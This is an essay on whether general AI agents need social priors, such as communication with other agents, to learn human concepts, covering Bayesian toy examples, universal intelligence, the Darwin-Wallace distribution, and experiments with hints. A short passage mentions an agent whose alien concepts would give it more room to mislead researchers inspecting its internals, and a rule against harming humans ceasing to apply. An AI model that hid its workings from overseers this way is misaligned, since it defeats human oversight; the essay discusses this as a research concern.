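# Social priors in artificial general intelligence: do agents need communication with others to learn human concepts?

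## What a prior is, and why data alone do not fix a concept

A social prior is an assumption that a learner brings to its data and that either comes from other agents or presupposes that they exist. An artificial general intelligence is a system that can learn roughly as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science disagree about whether such a system would need social priors to learn the concepts people use.

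Such an agent is a solitary learner: it learns from its own observations and rewards, and it exchanges no signals with other agents while it learns. The idea has serious backing. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of agents will learn mainly from experience, where today's systems learn mainly from human data. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. One of its investors describes the aim, in Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, as a system that discovers all knowledge from its own experience and without human data, language included. (An agent that never sees human data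 could still trade signals with other artificial agents, and then it would not be solitary.)

### Eight objects, 256 groupings

A concept is a way of grouping things. Human-relevant concepts are the groupings people use to think, talk and cooperate, such as "chair", "seven", "promise" or "mistaken belief". A very small example world shows why observation alone does not determine which grouping a learner acquires.

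A learner sees eight shapes, each large or small, square or triangular, and black or white, and has to find out which belong to a certain group. Somebody might name the members, or the learner might find food by lifting them. Psychologists have studied sets like this since Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published their experiments in 1961, and *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a later version with exactly these shapes. Each shape is either in the group or out of it, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible groupings.

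Now the learner gets four labels. The large black square and the small white square belong to the concept, and the large white triangle and the small black triangle do not. Four shapes are still unlabeled, and each could go either way, so 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 groupings fit the labels. These include "square" and "large and black, or small and white".

A prior is the probability a learner assigns to each hypothesis, here a grouping, before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each grouping's prior by the probability of the observed labels if that grouping were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When the labels contain no errors, their probability is 1 under the 16 groupings that fit them and 0 under the other 240. The labels therefore rule out 240 groupings but don't change the relative probabilities of the remaining 16, so any preference for "square" over the other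 15 comes from the prior.

If the learner had no preference, every grouping would start with probability 1/256. A hypothesis with probability *p* is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits from certainty, so the learner would start 8 bits away, gain one bit per label, and need all eight labels. It would also never generalise. After four labels, 16 groupings would remain, half of which include the large white square, so the learner's guess about that shape would still be a coin toss. This is a small example of the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible labellings. A version of the theorem appears in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) concludes from the theorem that learning from data requires making assumptions about them.

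People do have a preference for simpler groupings. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, found that a grouping is harder to learn the longer the shortest logical formula that defines it, where length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. "Square" has length 1, and "large and black, or small and white" has length 4. Length and one other factor, whether the smaller or the larger set counted as the examples, together explained about half of the variation in people's performance. Length alone is still good enough for a rough human-like prior.

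Suppose the learner assumes that exactly four of the eight shapes belong. There are 70 such groupings: six of length 1, six of length 4, 56 of length 6 and two of length 10. Each gets a weight of 2<sup>−length</sup>, so every additional mention of a feature halves the weight, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. If the right answer is "square", and the fifth and sixth labels happen to fall on the two remaining squares, learning proceeds as follows.

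| Labels seen | Flat prior: probability of "square" | Bits left | Simplicity prior: probability of "square" | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 8 | 11.8% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 4 | 80% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 3 | 94% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 25% | 2 | 100% | 0 |

The simplicity prior is worth almost five bits before the first label arrives. Nearly two of those come from the assumption that four shapes belong, and about three from the preference for short formulas. The same prior is a handicap when the answer is one of the two groupings of length 10. The learner then starts about 12 bits away, four further than with no preference at all. So a prior helps to the extent that it fits the problems a learner actually meets, which is also how *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) treats the theorem's bearing on real machine learning. (The universal prior, which gives an environment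 the weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, extends the preference for short descriptions to everything a computer could generate.)

The length of a formula depends on which features count as basic. Suppose a second learner perceives "matching", which is true of large black and small white shapes, and "clashing", which is true of the rest, instead of black and white. For this learner, "matching" has length 1 and "black" has length 4. Given the same four labels and the same rule for weighing formulas as the first learner, it assigns 47% probability to "square" and 47% to "matching", so it cannot tell which grouping to use. A preference for simplicity therefore produces human concepts only if the learner also has features similar to those humans have, and much of the disagreement between the schools is about where those features come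 from.

In the toy world, the ambiguity disappears once every shape has a label, but outside it there is no complete list of things to label. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) retells the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's case of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "temporal stage of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and each reading fits whatever the linguist later observes of the speaker's behaviour. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) point out that children never seem to consider most of the logically possible readings.

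Priors in this exact form are rare in working systems. A prior is the probabilistic form of an inductive bias, which is anything in a learner's design or training that makes it prefer one generalisation to another that fits the data equally well. Some biases are hard limits, like the assumption above that exactly four shapes belong, and others are soft, like the penalty on long formulas. Soft biases matter more in large neural networks, according to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on language models and linguistics. A learner can also acquire a bias through training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) stresses that a previously trained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one that starts from scratch. A bias's origin is thus separate from what it favours, and two learners with quite different histories could share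 the human bias.

### What "social" and "needed" can mean

Other agents may be just another part of a learner's environment. The learner has to predict a rival that takes its food, as it has to predict the weather, but the rival is much harder to predict. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) argue in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a learner with no prior expectations about such agents would need very long experience and vast computing power to model them. A learner that doesn't communicate can still try, since watching others involves no exchange of signals.

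Live communication differs in that the partner responds to what the learner does or says. For example, the learner picks up the large black triangle, and the partner shakes her head. For this reason, Potapov and colleagues hold that social life goes beyond predicting others. Agents can share parts of their models of the world, ways of behaving, and even standards of what is worth pursuing. Through this sharing, a society accumulates inductive bias.

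A learner can also use a record, which is the stored output of other people's communication, such as text or video. A record of everyone who ever sorted the eight shapes might contain every label a learner could want, but it cannot respond to the learner's guesses. Language models learn mostly from records. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) grants that this is a good way to learn general statistical associations, but calls it "very far from interactive communication", in which speakers update what they know step by step. An agent that learns from records is still not a solitary learner, because it draws on more than its own observations.

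A social prior need not come through any of these channels. One theory in developmental psychology holds that humans are born with certain assumptions, and Chollet's list of them includes the expectation that some objects are agents with goals. That expectation presupposes other agents, which makes it a social prior even if no other agent taught it. Social and inborn priors are therefore less distinct than the dispute between the schools suggests.

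The claim that social priors are "needed" can also be weaker or stronger. The weakest version is that they speed up learning, as the simplicity prior did when it cut the number of labels required from eight to six. A stronger version is that they are needed in practice, because learning without them would take more data, time or computing power than any real agent has. The weaker claim can lead to the stronger one as the number of features grows. Three yes-or-no features give eight distinct objects, but thirty give more than a billion, and a learner with a flat prior would need a label for every one.

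The strongest claim is that a learner needs social priors in principle, meaning that no amount of solitary experience would be enough. This could be true because the learner may give a concept a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The learner in the table did this with the 186 groupings that do not have exactly four members. It could also be true because the life of an agent without partners may contain no instances of the concept.

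Potapov and colleagues make the practical claim but not the strongest one. They write that an unbiased agent could learn to take up what society has to offer "given enough time", though they doubt that this holds for values. An efficient agent must have the ability from the start. The difference between these claims matters when interpreting evidence. An experiment in which partners halve the learning time supports the weakest claim, but it does not show whether a lone learner would eventually have learned the concept.

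### Why an agent's concepts matter to people

An instruction works only if speaker and hearer group things in roughly the same way. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. If told to watch for wolves, a system like that would raise the alarm at an empty snowy field and miss a wolf standing on grass. They argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before people can give the systems human values, because values are about things, and the two sides first have to agree on what those things are.

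The same difficulty arises when a machine tries to work out what a person wants. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through certain unlocked buildings. She does not know they are unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the buildings are unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

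They built this situation as a maze and compared two programs that infer goals from behaviour. One inferred only Alice's rewards from her route, while the other jointly inferred her rewards and her beliefs about the layout. When Alice did not understand the shortcuts, she reached her preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The rewards-only program inferred with confidence that she preferred the other goal, but the joint program identified her preference correctly. A hundred human participants who watched the same routes reasoned much as the joint program did. The possible loss in performance also has a mathematical bound, which grows in proportion to the gap between the real layout and the one the person has in mind.

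The better program, though, could represent Alice's view of the maze without having to adopt it. An agent with very strange concepts of its own might still model human concepts well enough to follow a request, much as an anthropologist can describe a taboo without obeying it. People may need a machine only to model their concepts, not to share them.

Human concepts seem hardest to do without when specifying an agent's goals. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* starts from the stock example of a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It can pursue that goal only if its model of the world contains paperclips. Similarly, a rule against harming human beings would stop applying if the agent later revised its model so thoroughly that "human being" no longer referred to anything in it. Such an agent would also be harder for people to predict. Researchers who inspect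 a system's internal workings look for concepts they can recognise, so unfamiliar concepts would give the system more room to mislead them.

Researchers disagree about where an agent could get the prior that leads to human concepts. Some think it comes from partners, through teaching, naming, joint activity and shared conventions. Others think it comes from the structure of the world, because some groupings serve almost any capable learner better than the alternatives. Nativists think it is inborn and consists of expectations about objects, agents, number and space. Still others think it comes from stored human communication, because learning a language from its texts includes learning the groupings that its words mark.

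## The argument from formal theories of intelligence: other agents are improbable under a simplicity prior

The argument that agents need communication partners has a mathematical version. The universal prior gives each environment a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment. According to this argument, environments that contain other agents get almost none of the total weight.

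Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use this prior to define intelligence for any machine. They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as long as a computer could calculate the probabilities. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. If *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, the agent's universal intelligence is

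Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> · *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, since infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Most people would call 10 the intelligent answer. A test of intelligence should therefore reward agents, on average, for preferring the simpler explanation, and weighting simpler environments more heavily achieves this.

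IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would collect nearly all the reward in a chess environment. But that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless almost everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has yielded the most reward after each observation, and follows it nine times out of ten, has a higher universal intelligence.

An idealised agent called AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier, would get the highest possible score. AIXI starts with the weights 2<sup>−*K*</sup> as its prior, updates them by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. It still matters here because the agent that would do best on the test has as its prior the same weights that the examiner gives to environments.

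### Why other agents get so little weight

The value of *K* depends on a reference machine, the computer used to measure program length. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) object that for many reference machines the probability of an environment containing living things is "almost 0". A test based on the universal prior might therefore be like a test of agents for a lifeless place such as Mars. In their view, intelligence evolved through dealing with other minds, and they cite work by Michael Tomasello and others in which children did better than chimpanzees at social tasks but not at physical ones.

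If adding a second agent to an environment made the environment's shortest program 1,000 bits longer, its weight would fall by a factor of 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. An agent could fail in every such environment and its universal intelligence would barely change.

This argument assumes that someone has to write the second agent into the program. But a short program that runs a few physical laws for long enough might produce agents without any extra code. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention earlier work on computable universes in which life could emerge, but they don't calculate how much weight such universes would have, so "almost 0" is a plausible estimate rather than a proven result.

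Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, report that people usually scored about as well as fairly simple learning programs on early tests of this type. One of several explanations they consider is the lack of other agents worth interacting with. The original design placed two further agents in each environment, but their behaviour came from randomly generated programs and was too primitive for social behaviour to arise. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, say it is "virtually impossible" to get social behaviour by generating environments at random from the formal definition.

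### Measuring simplicity by ease of communication

One fix keeps the preference for simplicity but measures simplicity differently. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) proposes the Embodied Communication Prior, under which an entity is simple if it is easy to communicate within a community of agents with bodies.

A community's vocabulary could make up for a feature that a learner lacks, as the example of the eight shapes shows. One of the two learners perceived "matching" (large and black, or small and white) as a basic feature, and after four labels it could not choose between "square" and "matching". Suppose this learner lives in a community with words for size, shape and colour but none for "matching". Its neighbours need one word to convey "square" and four to convey "matching". If each additional word halves a grouping's weight, the learner's probability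 for "square" rises from 47% to 80%, the same as for a learner that sees colours as people do.

In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe later tied the idea to evolution, proposing that human intelligence evolved largely because people had to interact in surroundings that they all perceived and acted in. Humanlike forms of memory, such as separate memories for facts, skills and events, would be simple under a prior based on communication in those conditions. Goertzel and Monroe also see a weakness in any definition of intelligence based on simplicity, because the result depends on who chooses the measure. The choice stops mattering for extremely complex things, but it does matter at the medium scale where real agents work. Much of intelligence may consist of finding the right language for describing the world.

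Goertzel's proposal leaves that choice to a community. This explains why human concepts would seem simple to a learner among humans, and it also implies that different concepts would be simple in a community with different senses and bodies. But the learner in the example needed its neighbours only because its own features were unusual. A learner with human colour vision would have reached 80% on its own.

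### Filling the environment with survivors

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues change the test worlds instead. They call their proposal the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the two discoverers of natural selection.

1. Draw a base environment μ with probability 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>. At each step it takes an action from every agent and gives each one an observation and a reward between −1 and 1. It treats all agents alike.
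2. Draw *m* agents independently, each with probability 2<sup>−*K*(π)</sup>. The probability of this starting world is the probability of the environment multiplied by those of all the agents.
3. Run the world for one step and calculate *R*, each agent's average reward so far.
4. Let each agent die with probability *d*(*R*) = δ(1 − *R*)/2 + ε, and put a new agent in the place of each dead one.
5. With a small fixed probability *c*, swap the environment for a newly drawn one and keep the agents.
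6. Repeat from step 3 until *i* steps have passed. Each agent now has a new probability. Multiplying these by the original probability of the environment gives the Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree *i*.

The constant δ sets how strongly reward affects survival, and ε is the risk that even a perfect agent runs. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and with average rewards that stay the same over time, agents fare like this:

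| Average reward *R* | Chance of dying at each step | Chance of surviving ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 35% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.01% |

Swapping the environment prevents agents from succeeding by specialising. An agent that has adapted only to one maze loses its advantage when the maze is replaced, but the other agents remain. Since most of the base environments are very simple, the difficulty must come mainly from the other agents. At degree 0, the agents are as primitive as the universal prior makes them. Capable agents become more probable as *i* grows, just as a mammal is more probable on Earth today than in the Precambrian. The agents don't reproduce, mutate or inherit traits, so the process selects for success within a lifetime.

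The strength of this selection depends on where the new agents in step 4 come from, and the definition allows two sources. If they always come from the universal prior, an agent's long-run share of the population is proportional to its prior probability times its average lifespan. In the example, perfect agents live for ten steps on average and the worst agents for 1.7, so selection can improve the odds of the best over the worst at most sixfold. A clever agent whose program is 1,000 bits longer than its rivals' would still be almost absent from the population.

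If the new agents come from the current distribution, the advantage compounds. A rare agent with perfect rewards, among agents that average 0, increases its share by 25% per step at first, so it would make up a handicap of 1,000 bits in about 3,100 steps. Unless ε is almost zero, only this second version includes capable agents in the test.

Nobody can calculate the distribution exactly, since it inherits the problem with *K*, and it requires choices of *m*, *i*, *c*, δ and ε. The proposal therefore includes an approximation, in which examiners would test a first generation of agents, put the best ones into the environments of the next test, and repeat the process. No step requires human language or human examinees, and the tests could become harder without limit because the agents in them would keep getting better.

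### One model or a mixture of all of them

Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the universal prior in the 1960s, had a predictor use every hypothesis at once, each weighted by its current probability. Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011) argue in *Compression and intelligence* that agents in cooperative social environments do better with a two-part code, which first states a single hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data.

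After four labels, the learner with the simplicity prior gives "square" 80%, "large and black, or small and white" 10%, and four more complicated groupings 10% between them. The mixture of these groupings predicts with 85% probability that the large white square belongs to the group. The mixture compresses the four labels slightly better than the two-part code, to 2.8 bits instead of 3.1. But the two-part code uses all 3.1 bits to state the hypothesis "square", which implies all four labels, and the learner can communicate that hypothesis in one word. To communicate the mixture, it would have to describe six groupings and their weights. Solomonoff's mixture has infinitely many members, so no finite message could list them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider a single concise model crucial for communication for this reason.

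The learner could avoid this by sending its partner the four labels, from which a partner with the same prior would rebuild the entire mixture. It could also keep the mixture for its own predictions and name the most probable hypothesis only when it talks. So an agent that communicates needs to be able to extract a single model from what it knows, but it doesn't have to think in single models. The argument gives a reason why concepts should be discrete and short enough to say, but no reason to prefer "square" to an equally short grouping that people never use.

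### Building the expectation into the agent

Potapov and colleagues would build the bias into the agent itself as some theory of mind, an understanding that other agents have beliefs and goals of their own. This should shift the universal prior without excluding any environment. Without such a bias, they add, an agent might have to repeat all of evolution to gather enough information by acting in the real world.

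In theory, such a shift need not lower any environment's weight by much. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the fact that mixing a universal prior with any other suitable environment gives another universal prior. That environment can itself be a mixture, so an agent could keep half of its prior as it is and spread the other half over social environments. Every environment would keep at least half of its old weight, a loss of at most one bit. A social environment with an old weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup> would rise to about 2<sup>−11</sup> if it received a thousandth of the new half.

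Both priors are universal, so universality alone does not determine how probable other agents are. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede in a footnote that some reference machine could make the universal distribution match theirs, at least approximately, although finding that machine would be about as much work as defining the distribution. The usual defence of *K* is that changing the reference machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Legg and Hutter expect that constant to be small for reasonable machines, but they admit that the choice of machine can change how agents rank and that nobody had found an elegant way of making that choice. If social worlds are at a 1,000-bit disadvantage under one machine, a constant of that size could be enough to remove it under another.

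### Improbable does not mean unlearnable

Even if the complaint is right that a reasonable universal prior gives social worlds very little weight, it concerns the distribution used to evaluate agents, which can differ from an agent's own prior. An agent might do well in a test full of social worlds because it expected other agents from the start, or because it learned about them quickly once it met some. The test's weights and the best prior have to match only for an ideal agent like AIXI.

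Solomonoff proved a limit on how much error a bad starting weight can cause in a learner that only predicts. The learner sees a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability for each next symbol. Its error on each symbol is the squared difference between that probability and the true one. If the learner uses the universal prior, its expected errors over an endless sequence add up to at most (ln 2 / 2)·*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process behind the sequence. The limit rises by about 347 for every 1,000 bits added to that length.

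A learner that gives a probability of one half to a symbol that is in fact certain has a squared error of 0.25, so a total squared error of 347 is equivalent to about 1,390 such guesses. At one symbol per second, that would be 23 minutes of guessing, though the errors need not all come at the beginning. The limit grows in proportion to program length, so it would rise by 347 million if a human partner took a billion extra bits to describe.

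This limit is easy to derive when the sequence contains no randomness. Suppose the learner always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, the hypotheses that agreed with it drop out, taking at least half of the remaining weight with them. The correct hypothesis starts with weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup> and never drops out, so the total can halve at most *K* times. The learner therefore makes at most *K* wrong predictions, which is the limit Leike and Hutter state.

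The strongest claim is therefore false for a pure predictor. A low prior probability for other agents does not stop it from learning to predict them, because that probability is never zero. The practical claim still holds, because Solomonoff's predictor, like AIXI, is incomputable, and a real learner cannot track every hypothesis until the evidence favors the right one. Even a learner that predicts what people do might not group things the way they do.

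### An agent that must act

The limit does not protect an agent that chooses its own actions. Such an agent sees only what follows from the action it took, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* attributes the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to this difference between passive prediction and action.

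Leike and Hutter show how badly this can go with what they call the dogmatic prior. It can be built around any computable policy, such as "never signal to anyone". It includes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again after a single departure from it, which they call going to hell. The prior gives this hell environment a weight of 1/2 and an ordinary universal mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε can be any small number (not the ε of the Darwin-Wallace distribution).

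With ε = 0.1, the agent starts out 91% sure that it would go to hell if it signalled. As long as it stays silent, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the 91% never changes. Signalling can be worth at most 0.09, which is the remaining 9% times the maximum reward of 1. If the agent expects a reward above 0.1 from silence, it stays silent. It may predict what follows from its silence very well, with a total error well within Solomonoff's limit, but it never learns what would have happened if it had signalled.

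The dogmatic prior is a deliberately bad choice, and it has no particular connection with social life. The same construction can produce an agent that talks to rocks forever. Other bad priors cause different failures. One makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime, and another, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes, keeps a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all. But Leike and Hutter also conclude that acting on any universal prior leads to too little exploration, so the prior's bias can persist indefinitely. They also show that AIXI's intelligence score can drop almost to the minimum if the measure uses a different universal prior. A handicap of 1,000 bits does limited harm to a predictor, but it may keep an agent that acts from ever trying the thing it would have learned from.

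A partner could help here. A commenter in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a learning phase in which a human operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions until it no longer believes in hell. The remedies Leike and Hutter mention are an added drive to explore, a preference for gaining knowledge, and optimism about untried actions, none of which requires a partner. A solitary learner with enough curiosity would also eventually try signaling, which any other agents present could notice.

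### Adding agents to a test

The 2012 experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured how the presence of other agents affects simple learners. Each test world had nine cells with random connections. Two special agents, Good and Evil, moved through it in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards behind. Each reward halved in value at every step until an agent collected it, and agents in the same cell had to share it.

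Six agents took the test. An "oracle" had access to Good's next move, a "follower" moved to Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and a third agent moved at random. The other three were the standard reinforcement learning programs Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, which keep tables of how well things have gone in each situation. Each agent took the test first alone and then with others, in 100 different worlds. Alone, the follower averaged slightly more than 0.5 and the random agent 0. In competition, the three learners did as follows.

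| Agents in the world | Steps | Average reward of the three learners |
|---|---|---|
| One learner alone | 10,000 | Close to the follower's |
| All six | 10,000 | No better than the random agent's |
| Three learners and the random agent | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners | 100,000 | Near 0.2 for two of them, about 0.1 for QV-learning |

The learners did badly mainly because their tables were so large. Another agent can be in any of nine cells, so each one multiplies the number of situations by up to nine, and five of them multiply it by up to 59,049. The random agent enlarged the tables as much as a clever one would have. Strong opponents mattered less, since the follower still earned a good reward with the oracle in the same world, and the learners did badly even after the oracle and the follower had left. The learners recovered somewhat when the random agent left too, although they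 also had ten times as many steps in that run.

In the cooperative setting, where every agent received the average of all rewards, the three learners and the random agent did even worse than in competition, because a learner could hardly tell whether its own move or another agent's had produced the reward. Without the random agent, cooperation gave slightly better results than competition, mostly for SARSA. When two Q-learning agents played as a team against two SARSA agents, the teams did about equally well, but in each team one member averaged around 0.13 and the other almost zero.

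Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that even one generation of dull agents makes the Darwin-Wallace worlds much harder. This gives the practical claim some support, since a learner with no expectations about other agents did badly among them. Yet much of the difficulty came from crowding, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo later stressed that the presence of other agents does not by itself make a situation social. A less specific bias might have been enough. A program that treats similar situations alike, as neural networks do, does not have to learn each of the 59,049 variants separately, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest trying such programs. The worlds also had no channel for messages, so an agent with information about where Good was heading could not pass it to the learners.

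## The argument from learning difficulty: other people's words as hints

Solomonoff's predictor considers all hypotheses at once, so it never overlooks one. A brain or an artificial neural network has only one arrangement of connections at a time and changes it gradually. It can therefore miss a concept that fits all its data because no series of small improvements leads to it. Bengio (2012) argues in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* that other people's words help people learn such concepts.

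### How a lone learner gets stuck

A neural network consists of simple units in layers, joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, a program measures how wrong the network's answers are and changes each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces θ with θ − α*g*, where θ stands for all the connection strengths, *g* for the estimated slope of the error and α for a small step size. Like a walk downhill in fog, training can end in a local minimum, a hollow from which every small step leads up, even if there is a much deeper valley elsewhere. Bengio calls any point where training stalls an effective local minimum, since it is hard to check whether it is a true local minimum.

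Bengio supposes that brains learn in a similar way, because the connections between neurons also change only gradually. Abstract concepts would then be especially hard to learn. One layer of neurons can detect an edge in an image, but the situations that bring to mind "human" or "Riemann integral" have so little in common on the surface that only a long series of transformations can group them. This requires many layers, and networks with many layers were hard to train. In the experiments Bengio cites, adding layers sometimes made results worse, and no two training runs ended with the same solution. Training the layers one at a time beforehand led to better solutions, which networks with random starting points never reached.

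So a person learning alone would be unlikely to find a highly abstract concept by chance. A few such concepts may be innate, since newborns can detect simple faces, but the Riemann integral is too recent to have become innate through evolution.

### How a word trains its hearer

Bengio proposes that people pass on a concept by exchanging a few bits of information about something they both perceive. They cannot copy connection strengths, because each strength is useful only in combination with the others in the same brain. The listener's brain already tries to predict what it will perceive next, including speech. Suppose a child and her father are looking at a square from the eight-shape example.

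1. The child's brain turns the image into inner features, layer by layer.
2. From these features it predicts what her father will say. It gives the word "square" a probability of, say, 1/8.
3. He says "square". The prediction error is −log<sub>2</sub>(1/8) = 3 bits.
4. The child's connections change slightly, so that the same image would make "square" more probable. This also changes her inner features, strengthening those that separate squares from triangles.

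The word acts as a label for the higher layers of the child's brain, although her father has no access to them and need not intend to teach her anything. Bengio expects the effect to be stronger if children especially care about predicting what their parents say. Pointing also helps because it shows which object the word refers to. Once the child knows enough words, a description can replace the scene, so she can learn about a danger without facing it.

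The father had to get the concept from somewhere too. In Bengio's account, ideas spread through a population, and people combine them into new ones. A thousand people searching separately are at best a thousand times as fast as one, but combining partial solutions can speed up the search far more. If an idea has three parts, and each guess at a part has one chance in a thousand of being right, guessing all three at once takes a billion attempts on average, while finding them separately takes about 3,000. Bengio admits that real ideas are less independent than these parts, because the value of one often depends on which others a person already has.

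### The test with three shapes

In 2013 Bengio and a colleague tested whether hints could help a stuck learner. Each picture was 64 by 64 pixels and contained three pentominoes, shapes made of five squares. The shapes came in two sizes and four orientations, and the network had to determine whether all three were of the same kind. Their own network had two parts. The lower part processed each of the picture's 64 blocks separately, and the upper part combined the results. During training, they gave the lower part hints that identified which of ten shapes, if any, was in each block.

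Gülçehre and Bengio (2013), in *Knowledge Matters*, reported that this network learned the task perfectly from a few tens of thousands of pictures, while all other methods did no better than chance. The journal version, by Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), gives a less clear-cut picture. These are the error rates on new pictures, where pure guessing gets about 50% wrong:

| Network | 20,000 training pictures | 40,000 | 80,000 |
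|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Best generic network | 50.5% | 45.0% | 31.9% |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Larger two-part network without hints | Not tested | Not tested | 6.7% |
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

The hints clearly helped, but with enough pictures the two-part network made good progress without them. It had another advantage, because its division into blocks matched the way the pictures were made. Hints also helped when they were used only at the start of training. After one pass through 40,000 pictures with hints, the network still got 39% of new pictures wrong, but after continuing without hints it made no errors on the test pictures by the 18th pass. More data was a poor substitute for hints, at least for one version of the network, which still had an error rate of 27.5% after training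 on more than a million fresh pictures without them.

But the number of pictures understates how much information the hints gave the network. Each picture came with 64 labels for its blocks, so 40,000 pictures came with 2.56 million labels. Without hints, the network got one yes-or-no answer per picture. Even ignoring the blocks labelled as empty, the hints contained 120,000 shape names. A human speaker would rarely describe a scene in so much detail, and Bengio himself stresses how little information speech can carry. Gülçehre and Bengio also note that people don't seem to need the names of the shapes to solve the task, though people already know a great deal about shapes.

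### A small network without hints

In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) solved the same problem without hints. They used a generic network that wasn't divided into blocks and had 98.5% fewer adjustable connections than the large network in the earlier work. They combined four recent improvements in training, including a better way to set the initial connection strengths and a method that keeps the signals between layers in a steady range. The network had a 1% error rate with 80,000 training pictures and solved the task completely with 486,000. They also rebuilt the original large network and found that it, too, made progress when trained for more than 1,000 passes.

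So the task is no longer evidence that a solitary learner cannot find such abstractions. The original learner got stuck because of its training method and because training ended too soon. Hints still reduce the number of pictures and the amount of training a given network needs. By 2016, Gülçehre and Bengio had acknowledged that true local minima were probably not the usual reason for stalled training, and that fairly deep networks could learn well from large amounts of labelled data.

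A network could pass this test by memorising the ten shapes, without any general concept of sameness. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, therefore tested networks on shapes absent from training, in a simpler version with two pentominoes per picture. An ordinary network learned to recognise whether the two were the same without a partner, hints or a special order of examples. It succeeded only if training allowed its inner features to change substantially, which Tong and Pehlevan controlled with a single number. When the features stayed close to their random starting values, the network needed many more training shapes and performed worse on larger pictures.

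Ramapuram and Webb also designed a harder task, called All-Pairs. Each picture contains 2*N* symbols of up to *K* kinds, and the network has to determine whether the symbols can be divided into matching pairs. They tried a version with eight symbols of up to four kinds and trained each network on up to 100 million pictures.

| Learner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| TypeNet, their own network | 100% |
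| Human expert | 99% |
| Relational network, which compares all pairs of locations | 87% |
| ResNet-34, a standard image network | 79% |
| VGG19, another standard image network | 51% |

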